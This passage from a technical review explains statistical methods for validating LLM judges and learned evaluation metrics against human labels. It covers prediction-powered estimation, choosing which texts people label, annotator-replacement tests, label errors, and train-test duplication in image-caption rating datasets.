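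Agreement with people also depended on the dataset. On AttributedQA, which has short factual claims, the models matched the human labels 93% and 88% of the time. On ExpertQA they matched 58% and 63% of the time, although with 40 sentences these figures could be off by 15 points. On Stanford-GenSearch the models' kappa with each other rose to 0.90, but their labels still differed from the human ones. Ding and colleagues conclude that LLM labels can supplement human labels only on the easiest dataset.

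The models may not have been wrong in every case. Both had instructions to reject a sentence if the evidence supported only part of it, and the people who labelled the four datasets may have been more lenient. But a developer who had only the two models' answers could not see that they differed from the human labels, whatever the cause. Agreement with people can vary widely even when two models agree closely with each other, just as it can when a student model agrees closely with its teacher.

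### Adding a small human sample to many metric scores

Suppose a developer wants to know how good a generator's summaries are on average. The metric has scored 10,000 of them, with an average of 80 out of 100. People have scored another 100, picked at random, and gave them an average of 70. The metric's average on those same 100 is 78. The developer could report the metric's 80, which is probably too high, or the human 70, which rests on only 100 texts. A prediction-powered estimate combines them:

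estimate = metric's average on the unlabelled texts + average of (human score − metric score) on the labelled texts

In this example, the estimate is 80 + (70 − 78) = 72. The metric overrates summaries by about 8 points, so the formula subtracts 8. The result is higher than 70 because the metric scored the labelled summaries 2 points lower than the rest, which suggests the random sample happened to contain slightly worse summaries.

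The estimate is unbiased even if the metric is badly biased, as long as the labelled texts are a random sample of the texts that the metric scored. If the metric gave every summary 10 extra points, its average on the unlabelled texts would rise by 10 and the gap would fall by 10, so the estimate would stay the same. The method is therefore useful for metrics trained on LLM labels, whose biases a developer may not know.

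A poor metric can still add noise, so statisticians multiply its scores by a weight:

estimate = weight × metric's average on the unlabelled texts + average of (human score − weight × metric score) on the labelled texts

With a weight of 0, this is the human average alone. With a weight of 0.5, the example gives 40 + (70 − 39) = 71. The best weight depends on how well the metric's scores correlate with people's. If r is that correlation and the metric has scored an unlimited number of texts, the best weight reduces the variance of the estimate to

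variance = variance with human labels alone × (1 − r²)

A metric whose correlation with human scores is r accounts for a share r² of their variation. Averaging the metric over unlimited texts removes the sampling error from that share, so only the rest has to be estimated from human labels. With a correlation of 0.6, 100 labels then give the same precision as 100 / (1 − 0.36), or about 156, labels used without the metric. With 0.9, they match 100 / (1 − 0.81), or about 526. If the metric has scored only 900 unlabelled texts, the equivalents fall to about 148 at 0.6 and 369 at 0.9.

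### Ranking metrics by the labels they save

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply this to comparing two translation systems. They replace each score with the difference between the two systems' scores on the same sentence. On six WMT datasets, they repeatedly drew 20 to 200 labelled segments and 800 unlabelled ones, and checked the estimates against the full set of human ratings. When they relied only on GEMBA, a prompted judge, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference about 30% of the time. The prediction-powered intervals based on the same judge contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human labels alone.

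Gao and colleagues also rank metrics by how many labels they would save. For each pair of systems, they square the correlation between the differences in human scores and the differences in metric scores, then average over all pairs. A result of 0.4 means a team could reach the same precision with about 40% fewer labels. The table shows some results for English–German translation in 2022, next to each metric's correlation with people's average scores for whole systems.

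| Metric | Correlation with people, whole systems | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-XXL | 0.953 | 15.5% |
| COMET-22 | 0.922 | 14.0% |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.895 | 10.2% |
| COMET-20 | 0.964 | 9.1% |
| chrF | 0.848 | 2.7% |
| BLEU | 0.685 | 1.3% |

Even MetricX, whose average scores closely match people's, saves only about 15% of the labels, so 100 labels with it are as useful as 118 without it. For English–Russian the best figure was 13.5%. A correlation of 0.6 would save 36%, but here the metrics have to predict which of two systems translated a given sentence better, and by how much. This is much harder than ranking whole systems, because the two translations are often similar and people's own scores are noisy. COMET-20 had a slightly higher system-level correlation than MetricX but saved far fewer labels, so system-level leaderboards are a poor guide to choosing a metric for this purpose.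 The metrics in the table date from 2022 or earlier, and newer ones may save more.

People should score both systems on the same sentences, because using different sentences for each system raised the variance of the prediction-powered estimate by between 11% and 167% on average, depending on the dataset. With very few labels, the standard test can also be unreliable, because the developer has to estimate the best weight from those same labels. In simulations with 20 labels and two equally good systems, the test wrongly declared one better up to 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences to see how large a gap chance can produce, kept the rate close to 5%.

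### Choosing which texts people label

A prediction-powered estimate measures the quality of generators. A developer may instead want to evaluate the metric itself, for example by measuring how well its scores correlate with human labels on individual texts. Developers usually have people label a random sample and calculate the correlation from those labels, but a small sample can easily be unrepresentative.

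*Metric Match*, a method for testing LLM judges by Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), uses other LLMs to choose a typical sample of texts for people to label. The other models score all the texts, which is cheap, and the developer calculates their average agreement with the judge. The developer then draws 20 random samples, each with as many texts as people will label, and calculates the same agreement within each one. Suppose it is 0.70 on all the texts, and 0.55, 0.69 and 0.82 on three of the samples. The developer sends people the sample with 0.69, because it is the closest to 0.70, and calculates the judge's agreement with people on those texts only.

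This only requires that a sample which makes the judge look unusually good or bad compared with other models also tends to do so compared with people. The models don't have to agree with people, so the assumption is weaker than treating their labels as correct, but it could fail if the models share a blind spot.

Across 15 datasets and four measures of agreement, *Metric Match* had an average error 18.7% lower than random selection and beat it in about 84% of comparisons. Unell and colleagues estimate that the method needs about a third fewer labels for the same accuracy, which would save up to $1,042 on one medical dataset. The advantage was smaller for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a judge's agreement is above the level a hospital requires. For these, the method beat random selection about 65% of the time.

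However, the estimate is no longer unbiased. Unell and colleagues accept this because an unbiased estimate from a handful of labels can vary too much to be useful. A developer who needs a guaranteed confidence interval should still use a random sample. The experiments tested only prompted judges, but the procedure would be the same for a student.

### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

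A correlation of 0.6 with human labels might be excellent or poor, depending on how well people agree with each other. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) instead tests whether a model's labels are at least as good as those of one more annotator. The test needs at least three people to each label the same 50 to 100 texts.

The developer sets one annotator aside and uses the others' labels as the standard, then checks for each text whether the model or the excluded annotator comes closer to that standard. A tie counts in favour of both. Suppose that, out of 100 texts, the model does at least as well as the annotator on 92, and the annotator does at least as well as the model on 93. The annotator is slightly better, but human labels cost far more, so the test subtracts an allowance from the annotator's share. An allowance of 0.1 lowers that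 share from 0.93 to 0.83. The model's share of 0.92 must exceed 0.83 by more than chance could explain, and with 100 texts it does.

The developer repeats this for every annotator and corrects for having run several tests. If the model beats at least half of the annotators, Calderon and colleagues consider using it instead of a person justified. They tried six LLMs with several prompts on ten datasets, and at least one combination passed on nine of the datasets. Commercial models such as GPT-4o did better than the open ones, and adding worked examples to the prompt generally helped.

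A developer who trains metrics would probably do best to run this test before the teacher labels 100,000 texts. The test requires 150 to 300 human labels and could reveal that the teacher is unsuitable. But the result depends on the annotators, since a model can more easily match people who are careless or who disagree a lot. A larger allowance also lets worse models pass. Because the test averages over all the texts, a teacher could pass despite a consistent mistake on one type of text.

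### Fitting a metric to 80 labels

In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan and colleagues use about 80 human labels to build a metric, not to test one. An LLM writes 17 candidate judges for the task, most with a single criterion such as "mentions the price". A search step then selects the most relevant metrics from these candidates and a library of 48 published metrics. A regression combines the selected metrics into one score, giving more weight to those whose scores vary most closely with the human labels. Ordinary regression is unreliable when there are almost as many metrics as labels and the metrics overlap heavily, so they use partial least squares regression, which first combines the metrics into a single scale.

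The table shows Kendall correlations with human judgments. The plain judge received the instructions the human annotators had used, and the small model is an encoder fine-tuned only on the human labels.

| Task | AutoMetrics (Qwen 3 32B) | Plain judge (Qwen 3 32B) | Fine-tuned small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.316 | 0.294 | 0.076 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.342 | 0.334 | 0.039 |
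| Product descriptions | 0.382 | 0.272 | 0.054 |
| Code suggestions | 0.145 | 0.025 | 0.049 |
| Travel plans | 0.365 | 0.276 | 0.223 |

Fine-tuning on so few labels was nearly useless on four of the five tasks. The same labels were more useful when they were used only to weight judges that already worked. The gain over a plain judge was large for product descriptions and code, and small for simplified sentences and chatbot answers.

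Ryan and colleagues write that AutoMetrics beat every alternative on all five tasks, but this is true only with Qwen as the judge. With GPT-4o-mini, its correlation on travel plans was −0.03, compared with 0.20 for the plain judge. The travel dataset has only 72 ratings in total, so both figures are very uncertain.

A team that fits a metric on all 80 of its labels can't reliably test it on the same labels, because the weights will suit those examples better than new ones. Testing on another 80 gives only a rough estimate, since a Kendall correlation from 80 texts has a sampling error of nearly 0.08. That is larger than the gap between AutoMetrics and the plain judge on two of the five tasks. With so few labels, it may be wiser to use them to test a metric that needs no fitting.

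### Disagreement and mistakes in the human labels

All these methods treat the human labels as the standard, but those labels have faults too. One is that the people labeling disagree, which can make a judge look better than it is. In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined MNLI, a dataset in which five people decided whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, for the five people with each other and for their majority label with Claude 3 Sonnet.

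| Examples | Share of dataset | Between people | Judge and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Fewer than four agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge seems as reliable as a person overall, but its advantage comes from the disputed examples. People's agreement with each other on these is close to zero, so almost any labeller would look good by comparison. In a simulation, Elangovan and colleagues found that even random labels could seem to match people well if enough of the examples were disputed.

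The gap between 1.00 and 0.83 exaggerates the judge's weakness, because the examples were chosen for being unanimous, which makes people's agreement on them perfect by definition. A sixth person would also have disagreed with the five on some of them. The judge gave a different answer from all five people on 11% of these examples, which is a more useful figure than the gap. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for disputed and undisputed examples, which any team with several labels per text can do.

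Other labels are wrong. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had four LLMs relabel 160 examples from each of four factual-consistency datasets. Two of the researchers then checked every example where the models' combined label differed from the original, without seeing either label. They found that 6%, 8%, 17% and 21% of the labels in the four datasets were wrong. When the models were more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, they were right over two thirds of the time.

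TrueTeacher's student had its lowest ROC-AUC on MNBM, the dataset with 17% wrong labels, so mislabelled examples may account for some of its apparent errors.

LLMs scored up to 15% higher with the corrected labels. However, Nahum and colleagues checked only the examples on which the models disagreed with the original label, so corrections could only turn the models' apparent mistakes into right answers. Labels stayed wrong where the models had made the same mistake as the original annotators. A developer who cleans a test set this way should also recheck a random sample of the examples on which the models and annotators agreed. Using the teacher to pick out suspicious labels is especially risky, because it would bias the test towards the teacher's opinions and so towards its student.

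### Test examples in the training data

Testing a metric on correct human labels can still give a misleading result if the metric was trained on them. In *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (November 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues audited Polaris, Nebula and Spica, three large collections of human ratings for image captions that developers use both to train and to test metrics. They matched images by their pixels instead of their file names, and found that 68.4% of the samples in the Polaris test set were also in the Spica training set. Nearly all of these samples had the same average rating in both sets.

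Four metrics trained on these collections were tested on data with almost no overlap with their training data, so the duplicates did not affect those published results. The duplicates matter when a metric's test set shares examples with its training data. Another metric, EXPERT, was trained on both Polaris and Nebula and tested on both test sets. Its training data contained half of the Polaris test samples and about a quarter of the Nebula ones. Zhang and colleagues did not retrain EXPERT, so they do not claim that its scores are inflated.

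To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues retrained two metrics with and without the duplicates. Pearl, which is trained on Spica, scored 61.3 on the Polaris test with the duplicates and 57.6 without them (Kendall correlation multiplied by 100). Removing training data can weaken a metric for other reasons, so they also compared the change on different parts of the test set. The duplicates raised Pearl's score by 6.4 points on captions it had seen and by 1.2 points on images that were new to it. The gain on the captions it had seen grew with each pass through the training data, from 2.5 points to 10.4, as it would if Pearl were memorising them. Pearl came twelfth among the 33 metrics in the comparison without the duplicates, and would almost certainly have come first with them.

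DENEB, which is trained on Nebula, gained less than one point from its duplicates, even though they made up half of the Polaris test set. This is partly because Spica stores a caption once for each rating, so Pearl trained on each duplicate about six times per pass, while DENEB trained on each one once. The type of model also matters, so the number of duplicates alone does not show how much they inflate a score. Duplicates would also undermine a prediction-powered estimate. A metric that has memorised the labelled texts makes smaller errors on them than on the rest, so the correction would be too small.

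The audit also found that a high correlation on these tests mostly reflects an easy skill. About a quarter of the Polaris samples have the lowest possible rating, usually because the caption doesn't belong to the image. Zhang and colleagues show that the Kendall correlation is a sum of two parts:

correlation = a × (2 × ROC-AUC − 1) + b × (correlation among the other captions)

ROC-AUC here measures how well the metric separates the lowest-rated captions from the rest, and a and b depend only on the mix of ratings in the test set. For Polaris, a is about 0.45. Recent metrics have a ROC-AUC of about 0.96, so spotting bad captions contributes 0.45 × 0.92, or 0.41, to a total correlation of about 0.6. These metrics differ mostly in how they rank acceptable captions, which contributes much less to the total. Translation metrics trained on GPT-4o's labels had a similar problem, because their poor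 results on good translations didn't show in their overall correlation.

After removing duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found that prompted judges scored highest on the three recent test sets. A simple linear model on top of an existing image encoder did about as well as Pearl, DENEB and a third specialised metric, or better. A developer should therefore compare a new student with a baseline like this before attributing its performance to its training labels.

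Developers can remove duplicates only when they can inspect the training data. If a student is trained on a commercial model's labels, they can search the student's training set but not the teacher's, which may include published human ratings. Newly collected ratings avoid this problem, even if there are only a hundred.
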